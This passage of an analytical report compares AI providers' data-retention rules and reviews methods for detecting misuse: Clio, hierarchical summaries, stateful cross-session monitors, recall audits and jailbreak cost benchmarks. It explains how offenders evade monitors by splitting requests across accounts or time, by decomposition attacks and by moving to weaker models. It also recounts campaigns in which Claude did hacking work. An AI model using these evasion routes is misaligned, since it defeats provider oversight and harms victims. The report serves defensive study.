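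The exception to deletion has also changed. In June, Anthropic could keep text past 30 days if the text was part of a safety investigation or the law required it. The later version replaces the investigation with a flag from an automated system, which is an easier condition to meet. Anthropic's separate list of covered models still refers to an investigation, and it describes 30 days as a minimum. Neither page limits how long the company may keep text under these exceptions. The changes give Anthropic more room to keep text than the June terms did, though they do not prove that its reviewers behave differently.

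#### The temporary exemptions

Anthropic suspended both models under the US export controls three days after the retention rule took effect. Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the rule unchanged, as Lutkus (2026) notes in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This Before Using*, a warning to regulated industries.

Anthropic partly reversed its policy in September. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system for customers to hold the stored text themselves, and gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable until the system was ready. The exemption now covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts eligible organisations, and others can ask to be considered through a form.

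The zero data retention (ZDR) exemption covers a customer's own internal business applications. A company that builds a product on Claude can pass ZDR on to its business customers only under terms agreed with Anthropic. This limit makes sense for misuse monitoring, since a company usually knows its employees but may know very little about its product's users. Anthropic can also change or withdraw the exemption, for example in response to misuse.

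Still, the exemption leaves open a gap that Anthropic had cited to justify the rule. If a thief steals an exempt customer's credentials, Anthropic has no stored conversations to compare with the thief's requests. The company accepted this risk for a limited time. The customer-held option entered public beta in late November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

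### Two designs on one cloud platform

Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use models from many companies, uses both designs. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days, and runs further automated analysis on it. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days. It keeps no traffic for Claude models released before Fable 5 that permit zero retention, such as Opus 4.8.

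If a user sends 20 related requests and the classifiers flag one, the later analysis would have only that request to work with for an OpenAI model, but all 20 for Fable. Amazon runs both systems, so its technical ability doesn't explain the difference. AWS says it reviews content only for models whose makers require human review, and Anthropic requires it.

Bedrock customers choose how much data retention to allow, including none. If a company chooses zero retention, its requests to Fable fail with an error unless it has an exemption. AWS's *Data retention* explains how administrators can lock that choice across an organisation.

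The June terms went further by requiring customers, at launch, to let Amazon share their data with Anthropic. AWS warned that the data would leave its "data and security boundary". InfoQ (2026) describes a policy template that administrators could use to block the data-sharing setting, with exceptions for approved accounts. AWS now stores the text and carries out any human review itself, and the old setting no longer sends anything to Anthropic.

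AWS's documentation is inconsistent about which data AWS may review. The abuse detection page says that flagged Fable traffic may go to human review, while the data retention page says that AWS may review data "on any request". A cautious customer would have to plan for any request to be reviewed.

Google Cloud's rules for Fable are less clear. Google still tells customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that they must enable sharing with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's systems analyse the data there, but neither company says so explicitly.

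The choice of cloud matters just as much for OpenAI's strongest models. Google Cloud keeps logs of all their traffic for 30 days by default, as OpenAI does when it sells access directly, but Bedrock keeps only what the classifiers flag. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, a customer that already has ZDR from OpenAI must apply again for its Google Cloud projects, and OpenAI decides whether to approve the request. Businesses and people planning misuse can both compare these terms before they buy access.

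### What zero retention leaves behind

Providers may store some data even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's systems can hold encrypted intermediate results from a prompt for up to 24 hours to answer similar requests faster. Google Cloud does something similar with Gemini, and on some models it writes the results to disk unless the customer turns this off.

Some features also store text, and customers can prevent this only by not using them. If a Gemini customer connects the model to Google Search, Google keeps the queries and context for up to three days. With Google Maps, it keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days. Google uses these copies for speed and debugging, so they add little to misuse monitoring, but a company that has promised its own clients zero retention needs to know about them.

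### Consumer plans

Providers tend to store conversations much longer for personal accounts than for business services, partly so that users can return to them. The periods below come from the companies' consumer rules as of late 2025.

Anthropic kept chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them. Otherwise, it removed a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deleted it. If its systems flagged a chat for breaking the rules, Anthropic could keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. The scores would let the company recognise a repeat offender long after it had deleted the text. An archived version of Anthropic's privacy policy also allowed the company to use flagged chats to improve its detection of violations, though it did not otherwise train on users' conversations at the time.

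ChatGPT saved conversations until the user deleted them, and OpenAI then removed them within 30 days unless it had a legal or security reason to keep them. OpenAI also deleted "temporary" chats, which do not appear in the user's history, after 30 days. Its rules set no fixed limit on how long it could keep a flagged chat for security reasons.

Google's Gemini app deleted conversations after 18 months by default, and users could change this to 3 or 36 months. Google still held chats for up to 72 hours when users turned off saved activity. If human reviewers had read a chat, Google kept it for up to three years, even if the user deleted the original. Google used these reviews to improve its products as well as for safety, so a long retention period did not mean that anyone suspected the user of misuse.

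### The rules side by side

The table gives the default rules, excluding legal duties and the special handling of suspected child abuse images. The Azure row shows the rules as of July 2025, and the consumer rows show the rules as of late 2025.

| Service | Stored by default | For how long | What a flag changes | When staff may read text | Who can opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Longer storage if needed to prevent harm | Flagged text under Safety Retention; no general rule given for default logs | Customers with approval for Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR |
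| Gemini API | Prompts, context and outputs | 55 days | Possible human review | After a flag or repeated suspicious activity | No opt-out listed |
| Google Cloud, ordinary Gemini models | No monitoring log | – | Prompt logging for up to 90 days | After a flag | Customers with a master agreement, by default |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Possible human review | After a flag | Approved projects, where the model's maker offers ZDR |
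| Azure, OpenAI models | No full log described | No period given | Automated review, then possible human review | When automated review is unsure or unavailable | Customers with approval for modified monitoring |
| Bedrock, OpenAI's closed models | No unflagged traffic | – | Storage for up to 30 days | Automated analysis only | Eligible customers, through ZDR |
| Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic | Up to 30 days | Possible human review by AWS | After a flag, or on any request, depending on the AWS page | Eligible customers, through ZDR until December 31, 2026 |
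| Anthropic's own platform, covered models | All prompts and answers | 30 days | Longer storage and possible human review | Through a controlled process, for example after a flag | Eligible customers, temporarily, for internal applications |
| Claude consumer plans | All chats | Up to 5 years with training allowed; otherwise until 30 days after deletion | Text for up to 2 years, scores for up to 7 | After a flag | Nobody; users can refuse training |
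| ChatGPT consumer plans | All chats | Until 30 days after deletion | Longer storage on security grounds | After a flag, among other cases | Nobody; temporary chats last 30 days |
| Gemini app | All chats | 18 months, adjustable | No separate period given | In selected reviews, with storage for up to 3 years | Nobody; turning activity off cuts storage to 72 hours |

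## Finding misuse that is spread over many requests and accounts

Anthropic and OpenAI agree that some misuse can be detected only when requests are read together. OpenAI's examples are users who repeatedly probe a model's safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. But aggregate signals, such as a count of refusals, can reveal some of these patterns without stored text. The case for continuous monitoring therefore depends on how much misuse can be found only in stored text.

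### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose that the odds that a user is an offender are 1 to 100,000 before the monitor sees any requests, and that the user then sends 40 requests, each 1.3 times as likely under misuse as under innocent use. One such request is almost no evidence of misuse. But if the requests are independent, so that each adds new evidence, the monitor can multiply the odds by 1.3 for every request. Forty requests multiply the odds by about 36,000, to 0.36 to 1, or a probability of 27 percent. That would justify a closer look, but not a ban.

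| Requests the monitor can combine | Odds of misuse | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 77,000 | 0.001% |
| 10 | 1 to 7,250 | 0.01% |
| 20 | 1 to 526 | 0.2% |
| 30 | 1 to 38 | 2.6% |
| 40 | 0.36 to 1 | 27% |

A short retention window can prevent evidence from accumulating. If the user spreads the 40 requests evenly over 120 days, a 30-day window holds about ten at a time, and the odds stay near 1 to 7,250. A three-day window works as well as a 30-day one if the user sends all 40 in a weekend.

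Splitting the requests among accounts has the same effect. Four accounts with ten requests each look like four separate users, each at 1 to 7,250. Keeping the text longer does not help until something links the accounts.

The calculation uses information from earlier requests, but the provider may not need to keep their text. It could score each request on arrival, multiply the score into a running product for the account, and delete the prompt. The provider could keep this single number for longer than any text.

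Saving only a score for each request works only if the score is right when the request arrives. A request for login page code looks ordinary until the same user asks for an email that imitates a bank, and a score saved for the first request would not reflect the second. A provider that stores the text can rescore the first request in light of the second, and can rescore old requests after it learns of a new kind of attack.

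The 27 percent figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If the true ratio is 1.2 instead of 1.3, the odds after 40 requests are only 1 to 68. A monitor that picks 40 mildly suspicious requests out of a history of thousands must also count the ordinary requests that are evidence of innocence. Real requests are also rarely independent. For example, a paid security tester may send all 40 for one legitimate reason. If the 40 belong to eight tasks and only one request per task adds new evidence, the odds with a ratio of 1.3 drop to about 1 to 12,000.

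### Signals that need little or no text

The number of refusals per account is about the simplest aggregate signal, and it is more informative if the system also records how similar the refused requests are. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes repeated near-duplicates of denied prompts as a strong sign that someone is trying to get around the safeguards. It also recommends watching for sudden changes in a session's apparent purpose, such as from general questions to requests for sensitive data.

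Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Anthropic cites in defence of its 30-day rule, produces near-duplicate prompts. A system can recognise them by converting each refused prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and comparing the embeddings. An embedding still carries some information about the prompt, but the provider does not have to keep the prompt itself or other users' prompts. Best-of-N jailbreaking is therefore a weak argument for storing all traffic.

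Other signals come from account records. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), a study of misuse spread across sessions, suggests linking activity by payment method, device fingerprint, login token and IP address, because these are harder for an offender to vary than user names.

Anthropic uses account data to counter distillation. The largest campaign it has measured, which it attributes to Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic looks for metadata and irregular activity that connect accounts to services reselling access to Claude. It then tries to trace the whole network to one organisation, because banning accounts individually is less effective. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Anthropic also describes a fixed instruction that the operators added to their prompts, so it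 almost certainly examined the text of some prompts as well as metadata.

In a fraud case from the same report, the conversation text was less useful. The operators of a network of fake dating apps used Claude to send about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Their instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no exchange showed the payments or the deception. But most of the accounts belonged to networks that resold access, which Anthropic often disrupts through its general checks for account abuse.

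Account data are less useful for detecting misuse when an offender uses somebody else's account. One hacktivist used stolen API keys to run a month-long campaign against European political organisations, and the traffic blended with that of the keys' owners. A count of refusals per key would mix the thief's requests with the owner's. A program that reads the text of the requests has a better chance of distinguishing, for example, a retailer's customer-service questions from an attack on a political party's website.

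Account data can also create false links between users. Students at one university may share an IP address, and a large company's API account may accumulate refusals of requests from thousands of unrelated people.

### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built Clio to learn what people use Claude for without having staff read their conversations. Clio turns a large sample of conversations into a map of topics (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

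In Clio, a model first extracts a few attributes of each conversation, such as its language and a short description of the task, and leaves out private details. Clio converts each description into an embedding, then uses k-means clustering to group descriptions whose embeddings lie close together. A model examines a sample from each group and writes a title and summary for the group. A run can produce thousands of groups, so Clio sorts them into broader categories. Analysts can then explore the groups on a map and colour them by measures such as their share of refused requests.

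When Anthropic uses Clio for general research, the system discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how summaries like Clio's can leak private information, gives 50 chats as an example of a minimum. Another model then grades the summaries of the remaining groups for privacy, and Clio removes any that contain private information.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off both the minimum group size and the privacy audit. A small number of authorised staff can then trace a group back to individual accounts.

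To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. The test did not measure what share of misuse Clio finds. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that rate, a provider with 100 million conversations a day would pay about $49,000 a day to process them all.

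Anthropic has used Clio to find coordinated abuse that no single conversation revealed. In one large group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were automated and working together, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also helped uncover a set of accounts that used the same complex prompt for sexual role-play, and others that resold access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues note that simple text matching would have missed several of these attempts.

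Grouping conversations can also improve the classifiers that a trigger-based system relies on. The researchers compared how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged each group with how concerning a separate model rated it. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the researchers found that the classifiers often wrongly flagged advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A provider can find errors like these in a sample of its traffic.

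Clio looks for patterns repeated across many conversations, so it cannot find an isolated extreme case. Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically based on how Clio groups their conversations. Authorised staff first read the conversations in a group, so those conversations must still be stored at that point.

### How summaries condense long agent sessions

Clio gives a broad view across users, while hierarchical summarisation examines one user's activity in depth. Sumers and colleagues developed hierarchical summarisation to monitor Claude's computer-use feature, which Anthropic launched in October 2024. An agent that clicks through websites for hours can produce more text and screenshots than a model can read at once.

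A model first summarizes each prompt and answer, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted and any real-world effects. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, and a model combines them into a report on the overall pattern, usually for a single user. The report assigns a level of harm and cites the interactions that support it. If a reviewer agrees that the report points to a possible violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's other ones. The random sample helps them notice when a few cited interactions are misleading about the user's overall activity.

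Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 percent complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. Both figures include summaries with minor defects. Reports on whole patterns are harder to check because they contain more inference. Sumers and colleagues call these reports highly reliable, but published no precision or recall for their harm ratings.

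The method can find harms that nobody listed in advance. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which its instructions did not specifically cover. Apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful behaviour it had found by February 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces, so it had been tested on few serious attackers.

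A summary is much shorter than the original, but it still describes what a person did. Anthropic applies the same access rules to both. A provider that kept only the summaries would hold less private text, but reviewers could no longer check the citations against the originals.

### Monitors that follow a sequence of requests

The published work on Clio and hierarchical summarisation gives no detection rate for misuse spread over many requests, but experiments on artificial attacks do. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) assembled tasks that the strongest models refuse and weaker open models cannot do. They found that answers to separate, harmless-looking questions could help an attacker complete them, and concluded that stateful defences, which remember earlier requests, were promising.

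To measure how much memory helps, Isak and Dressman ran three detectors, all using the same language model, on a balanced set of 336 scenarios.

| Detector | What it carries from one session to the next | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | Nothing | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| Compressed history | The 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Magnet | A checklist of what the user has obtained | About 95% | 75.0% |

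Magnet uses an expert-written list of capabilities, such as a working form that captures passwords. After each session, a model marks which of these capabilities the answers in that session gave the user. Magnet flags the user once the capabilities marked across their sessions cover enough components of a known attack.

Most of the improvement came from having any memory at all. If half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet caught about five more than the compressed history did, which is too few to show which is better. But Magnet did at least as well without carrying any text from one session to the next. This is the best evidence here that a provider can detect some cross-session misuse without keeping a log of conversations.

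A checklist covers only attacks that experts have already broken down into parts. If they add a new attack, they can check old sessions for it only if the text was kept. The test also favoured Magnet because Isak and Dressman studied only two kinds of attack, and each user's activity was all under one user ID.

The precision would also be much lower in ordinary traffic. Magnet's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 6 of 168 innocent users, or 3.6 percent, on a balanced set. If one user in 100,000 were an offender, the same error rate would produce nearly 5,000 false flags for every offender caught.

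The compressed-history detector follows a design from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026). The paper's benchmark includes 12 scenarios in which no single session looks threatening on its own. Azarafrooz presents the benchmark as large enough to show broad patterns but too small to rank models finely.

#### Catching an attack in time

A monitor may recognise an attack only after it has caused harm. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 AI agent transcripts. In each harmful transcript, they marked a window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. Flagging before the window interrupts work that is still harmless, while flagging after it is too late to prevent the harm.

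Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on attacks split into harmless-looking steps. A score of 1 means perfect separation of harmful and harmless transcripts, and 0.5 means chance. The score ignores timing, and every monitor did poorly on these attacks when the researchers counted only first flags that fell inside the window. Analyzing stored text hours later would miss the window for a fast attack, though it could still lead to a ban or help the victims.

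#### Looking across accounts

Magnet and the compressed-history detector can combine evidence from several sessions only if those sessions are linked to the same user. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for similar content instead. It scores each request separately, then uses an embedding to group it with similar requests from all users. Each group keeps earlier suspicious examples. When their combined scores pass a threshold, or when a new request looks suspicious but not bad enough to refuse outright, a language model reviews the related examples together and allows or refuses the request. The monitor adds negligible delay for about 99 percent of traffic.

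The researchers hid attack campaigns in harmless traffic and compared their new monitor with a standard one that saw a single conversation at a time. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81 to 87 percent of campaigns and wrongly refused requests in 2.4 to 3.1 percent of harmless conversations (the false-positive rate). The standard monitor caught 75 percent at a false-positive rate of 2.7 percent. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8 percent and the standard one 55 percent, both at a false-positive rate of about 1.5 percent.

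At a more sensitive setting, the new monitor caught 85 percent of campaigns in the heavier traffic, with false refusals in 4.3 percent of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught as many only at a false-positive rate of 9 percent. The new monitor also caught attacks about 30 percent earlier.

Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor while able to see all its scores. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated across sessions, but more history from a single conversation stopped helping after the first few thousand tokens. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of them under different user IDs. These results support the providers' claim that other conversations contain useful evidence that can't be found by looking at more of a single conversation.

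Brown and colleagues' results give less support to storing everything. The monitor's final check relies mainly on suspicious examples, so it resembles a trigger-based design with a very low threshold for keeping text. The monitor's error rate is also far too high for real traffic. For a provider with 100 million conversations a day, a false-positive rate of 1.5 percent would mean 1.5 million wrongly interrupted conversations. Brown and colleagues also report that the monitor's advantage narrows as the volume of harmless traffic grows very large.

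Grouping requests by similar content cannot fully replace knowing who is behind each account. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten monitoring policies against attackers whose accounts the service could not link. Every policy either failed to stop the attackers or blocked too many innocent requests.

### What exposed two real campaigns

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through both automated safeguards and investigations, so the total does not show how many of them could have been found only by comparing requests. Two 2025 campaigns, one of espionage and one of data extortion, can be examined more closely. Anthropic cites both to justify its 30-day rule.

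#### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Its software divided the work into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and its operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second.

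According to Anthropic, the "sustained nature of the attack" triggered detection. This fits the argument that the pattern revealed more than any single request, but it does not show that Anthropic needed stored text to notice the pattern. A simple count would pick up several requests a second. Comparing how much data went into the model with how much text came out would pick up the disparity that Anthropic's investigators also observed. Plenty of legitimate software sends requests at that speed, so these signals would probably have given Anthropic reason to investigate but not proof of misuse.

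Suppose Anthropic had stored nothing until such a signal fired. If the attack was still under way, the next few hours of text would probably have shown what the operators were doing, and Anthropic could have banned the accounts it knew about. Anthropic actually spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning more accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. Without text from before the signal, this would have been harder, and Anthropic might never have identified an organisation that the group had already attacked and left alone. Delaying the bans to gather more evidence would have let the attacks continue.

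Requests sent after the flag might have included some of the earlier history, because Claude kept detailed notes on targets and stolen credentials, and the operators used these notes to resume work after interruptions. Even so, starting storage after a trigger looks sufficient for stopping this campaign but much less reliable for tracing its victims.

#### The extortion case

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude harvested credentials, broke into networks and helped choose which data to take. It then analysed the victims' finances to set ransoms, some above $500,000, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation. It did not explain in its announcement what led to the discovery, so the case is poor evidence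 that only analysis across requests can expose such a scheme.

Some of the requests should have been recognisable as misuse on their own. A paid tester might scan a network or check stolen passwords, but has little reason to calculate how much a hospital can afford to pay for the return of its data. After the case, Anthropic built a classifier for this kind of activity and added a new detection method, which it did not describe.

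A classifier that caught the first ransom demand would have come too late for the first organisation, because the criminal already had its data. It could still have protected later victims if the criminal attacked them one after another. Anthropic could then have used stored text from the preceding weeks to find which other networks the criminal had entered, in time to warn organisations that had not yet received a demand.

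## How much misuse goes undetected, and how offenders adapt

Both campaigns are public because Anthropic caught them. The 832 accounts it banned for hacking over a year are also only the ones it detected, and they could be nine-tenths of the hackers on its platform or one-hundredth. Recall, the share of misuse that monitoring catches, can't be calculated from the ban total alone because it also depends on the cases Anthropic missed.

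A change in the total number of bans is just as hard to interpret. Bans rise when misuse grows, but also when classifiers improve, when the provider lowers a threshold, or when one offender opens many accounts, as in Alibaba's distillation campaign. If misuse grew fast enough, bans could reach a record even while the monitor caught a smaller share of it.

### Estimating the missed cases

The most direct way to estimate missed misuse is to have people or a stronger model audit a random sample of unflagged conversations. In the earlier example, a hypothetical provider handles 100 million conversations a day, and its first-stage classifier catches 950 cases of misuse and clears about 99.5 million conversations. An auditor reads 100,000 of the cleared conversations and finds no misuse.

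By the rule of three, if a random sample of n conversations contains no misuse, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. This bound is the rate p at which a sample of that size would have only a 5 percent chance of containing no misuse. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Here, the upper bound is 3 in 100,000, or about 3,000 missed cases among the 99.5 million, so recall could be as low as 950 divided by 3,950, or 24 percent. In the example, the classifier actually missed only 50 cases and had a recall of 95 percent, but the audit result is consistent with both figures. Even if the classifier had missed half of all misuse, an audit of this size would still have a 38 percent chance of finding none.

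| Conversations audited, with no misuse found | Upper bound on missed cases | Lower bound on recall | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 24% | 1,700 hours |
| 300,000 | 1,000 | 49% | 5,000 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 76% | 17,000 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 100 | 90% | 50,000 hours |

The largest audit in the table would take one person about 30 years. A model could do the first reading, but if it wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations, people would still have to check 30,000 of them. The audit also counts only misuse the auditor can recognise. A romance scammer's translation request would probably pass the audit for the same reason it passed the classifier.

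#### Sampling by classifier score

A provider can read fewer conversations to find missed cases if it samples more heavily from those with higher scores. It then weights each case it finds to correct for the uneven sampling. If it reads one in ten of the conversations in a group, each case found there counts as ten.

In the same example, the second-stage classifier clears about 495,000 conversations, 95 of which are misuse. Auditing 50,000 of the cleared conversations would probably find nine or ten cases, enough to estimate roughly how much misuse the second stage misses.

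But if the auditor can read only 100,000 conversations, that leaves 50,000 to sample from the 99.5 million that the first stage cleared. If those 50,000 contain no misuse, the upper bound on the first stage's misses doubles to about 6,000. Weighted sampling therefore gives a weaker guarantee against misuse that the classifier scores as entirely harmless, although it is good at finding near misses, which help to improve the classifier.

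#### Planted test cases

A provider can also send known examples of misuse through its own system and count how many the system flags. Since the provider knows how many it planted, a modest number of examples gives a precise estimate of recall. If the system flags 950 of 1,000 planted cases, its recall on cases of that kind is probably between 93 and 96 percent.

The result applies only to misuse that resembles the planted cases, so testers who copy past offenders learn only how well the system catches those offenders' methods. To test cross-session analysis, they also have to spread a planted campaign over days and accounts, as Brown and colleagues did when they hid artificial campaigns in harmless traffic.

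#### Outside reports and later investigation

Leads from victims, police or other companies provide a check on detection that does not depend on the provider's own classifiers. Suppose such leads identify 40 offenders in a year, and the provider's system had already flagged 10 of them. This suggests a recall of 25 percent if the 40 are typical of all offenders. They probably are not, because fraud victims complain, while nobody may ever report a user who researched a weapon and did nothing further.

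Outside researchers can also report weaknesses in the safeguards themselves, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that these researchers lack a safe and reliable way to do so. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, so an unreported one may remain usable for longer.

Finally, a provider can run a new classifier over old conversations. If the old classifier caught 60 cases and the new one finds 20 more, the old classifier's recall was at most 75 percent. It may have been lower, because both classifiers may have missed the same cases.

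### Audits need unflagged text

Several of these methods need text that a purely trigger-based design deletes. A provider that keeps full logs for 30 days can use the past month's traffic to audit a random sample or test a new classifier. If a provider keeps only flagged text, it can measure precision but not recall, unless it also keeps a random sample of the rest.

According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company may keep flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated safety review under Private Retention. The documentation does not specify whether the sample is random. If OpenAI favors requests that look somewhat suspicious, it can still estimate recall, but only if every request has some chance of selection and the company records that chance for each one it selects. Safety Retention, the alternative for customers who lose their exemption, covers only flagged text.

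A provider could also audit without keeping text. It could send a random share of requests to a slower, more accurate model as they arrive, record that model's verdict, and delete the conversation. This would reveal what the ordinary classifier misses in single conversations, but not campaigns whose individual requests all look harmless. Nobody could check the slower model's verdicts afterwards.

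### Assumptions that an adaptive offender strains

All these methods estimate a monitor's recall on misuse as it was when the sample was taken. Once offenders learn how the monitor works, some change their behaviour, and the estimate goes out of date.

Trigger-based monitoring relies on the assumption that text scoring below the classifier's threshold remains about as harmless as it was when the provider tested the classifier. Offenders can learn something about the threshold whenever the system openly blocks a request, but they learn much less from a flag that has no immediate effect. If this assumption fails, the provider misses the misuse and also loses the evidence of it, because it deletes text that scores below the threshold.

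A continuous design gives the provider another chance to examine that text, but only if the provider can also link the accounts that belong to one offender and retains text for longer than the campaign lasts. Sun and colleagues' simulated attackers prevented such linking. A longer retention window helps against a slow campaign, but it means holding more innocent people's text.

Both designs also assume that the offender uses a single provider, and a longer retention window does not help when that assumption fails.

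Tests of a monitor also need to account for offenders adapting. In a November 2026 case study, the UK AI Security Institute warned that the way evaluators select attacks can make a monitor look more reliable than it is.

### What safeguard tests measured in 2025 and 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives some of the clearest evidence of how much safeguards have improved. The institute's experts found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested. On one system, they needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to get answers to requests about biological misuse. On another, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. The institute expected a novice to take far longer.

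The improvement was uneven. Some recent systems still failed against basic, widely available jailbreaks, and the best-defended systems were often much weaker outside biology. The institute found that a system's resistance depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into defending it. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In February 2026, the institute introduced an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

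FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four models under identical conditions. The nonprofit's researchers built a toolkit that combined known types of jailbreak into new attacks, then sent several hundred thousand prompts. They estimated what an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

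| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains tested; $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort to learn from failed attempts. FAR.AI found that, for some models, expertise increased the number of working jailbreaks about tenfold. The researchers also held some attacks back, so the highest figure does not show what a skilled team with its own methods would need to spend.

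The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures the chance that a single attempt will succeed. In November 2026, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4 percent for requests about chemical weapons and 2.9 percent for requests about biological weapons. The rates for Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7 and 6.2 percent.

A low success rate per attempt may still give poor protection against a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, 50 of them at 1.4 percent would produce at least one success about half the time. They would probably also produce dozens of failures, which the provider can detect by counting refusals per account. The safeguard is therefore much more useful if the provider acts on failed attempts.

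In practice, the chance of success depends on the attacker's skill, so attempts are not independent. Gray Swan's public contest in November drew 4,508 participants, who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About 2.8 percent of the messages succeeded, but only 1,179 participants, roughly a quarter, had any success. The most skilled attackers are therefore more dangerous than the average rate suggests, and most other people are less so.

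#### One safeguard can hide the failure of another

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on November 17 (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An early version with the separate biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests on a test about evading biological screening, while versions with the full production safeguards refused every time. Testing only the complete system would have missed this weakness in the underlying model. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request on the test even without the classifiers.

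Results can also change after launch. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks model responses to a fixed set of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most scores stayed flat between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 percent. Recall would also need to be measured repeatedly, since a change to a classifier can affect both the misuse it catches and the harmless requests it blocks.

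#### What the tests leave out

None of these success rates estimates the share of misuse that a monitoring system detects. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, points out that current evaluations mostly test safeguards on the model and don't examine parts of the wider system, including monitoring after release. An attacker who gets an answer in a test has beaten the block, but in real use the provider might still detect the activity later and ban the account.

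The tests are also little evidence of how much harm an attacker could do with the answer. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises testers for stopping as soon as a model produces harmful text and for rarely checking what the same person could achieve with an ordinary web search. The UK AI Security Institute similarly warns that its own results do not measure whether an answer was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

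### Moving to another model

Providers differ widely, so offenders can switch to one with weaker safeguards instead of evading a strict monitor. FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so security depends heavily on the weakest model within reach. This is plausible, but FAR.AI measured the models' weaknesses, not whether offenders switch between them.

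Displacement also makes a provider's own figures harder to interpret. If the most careful offenders leave, the provider's ban count may fall, and its recall may rise because the remaining offenders are easier to catch. Neither change would show that total misuse had fallen.

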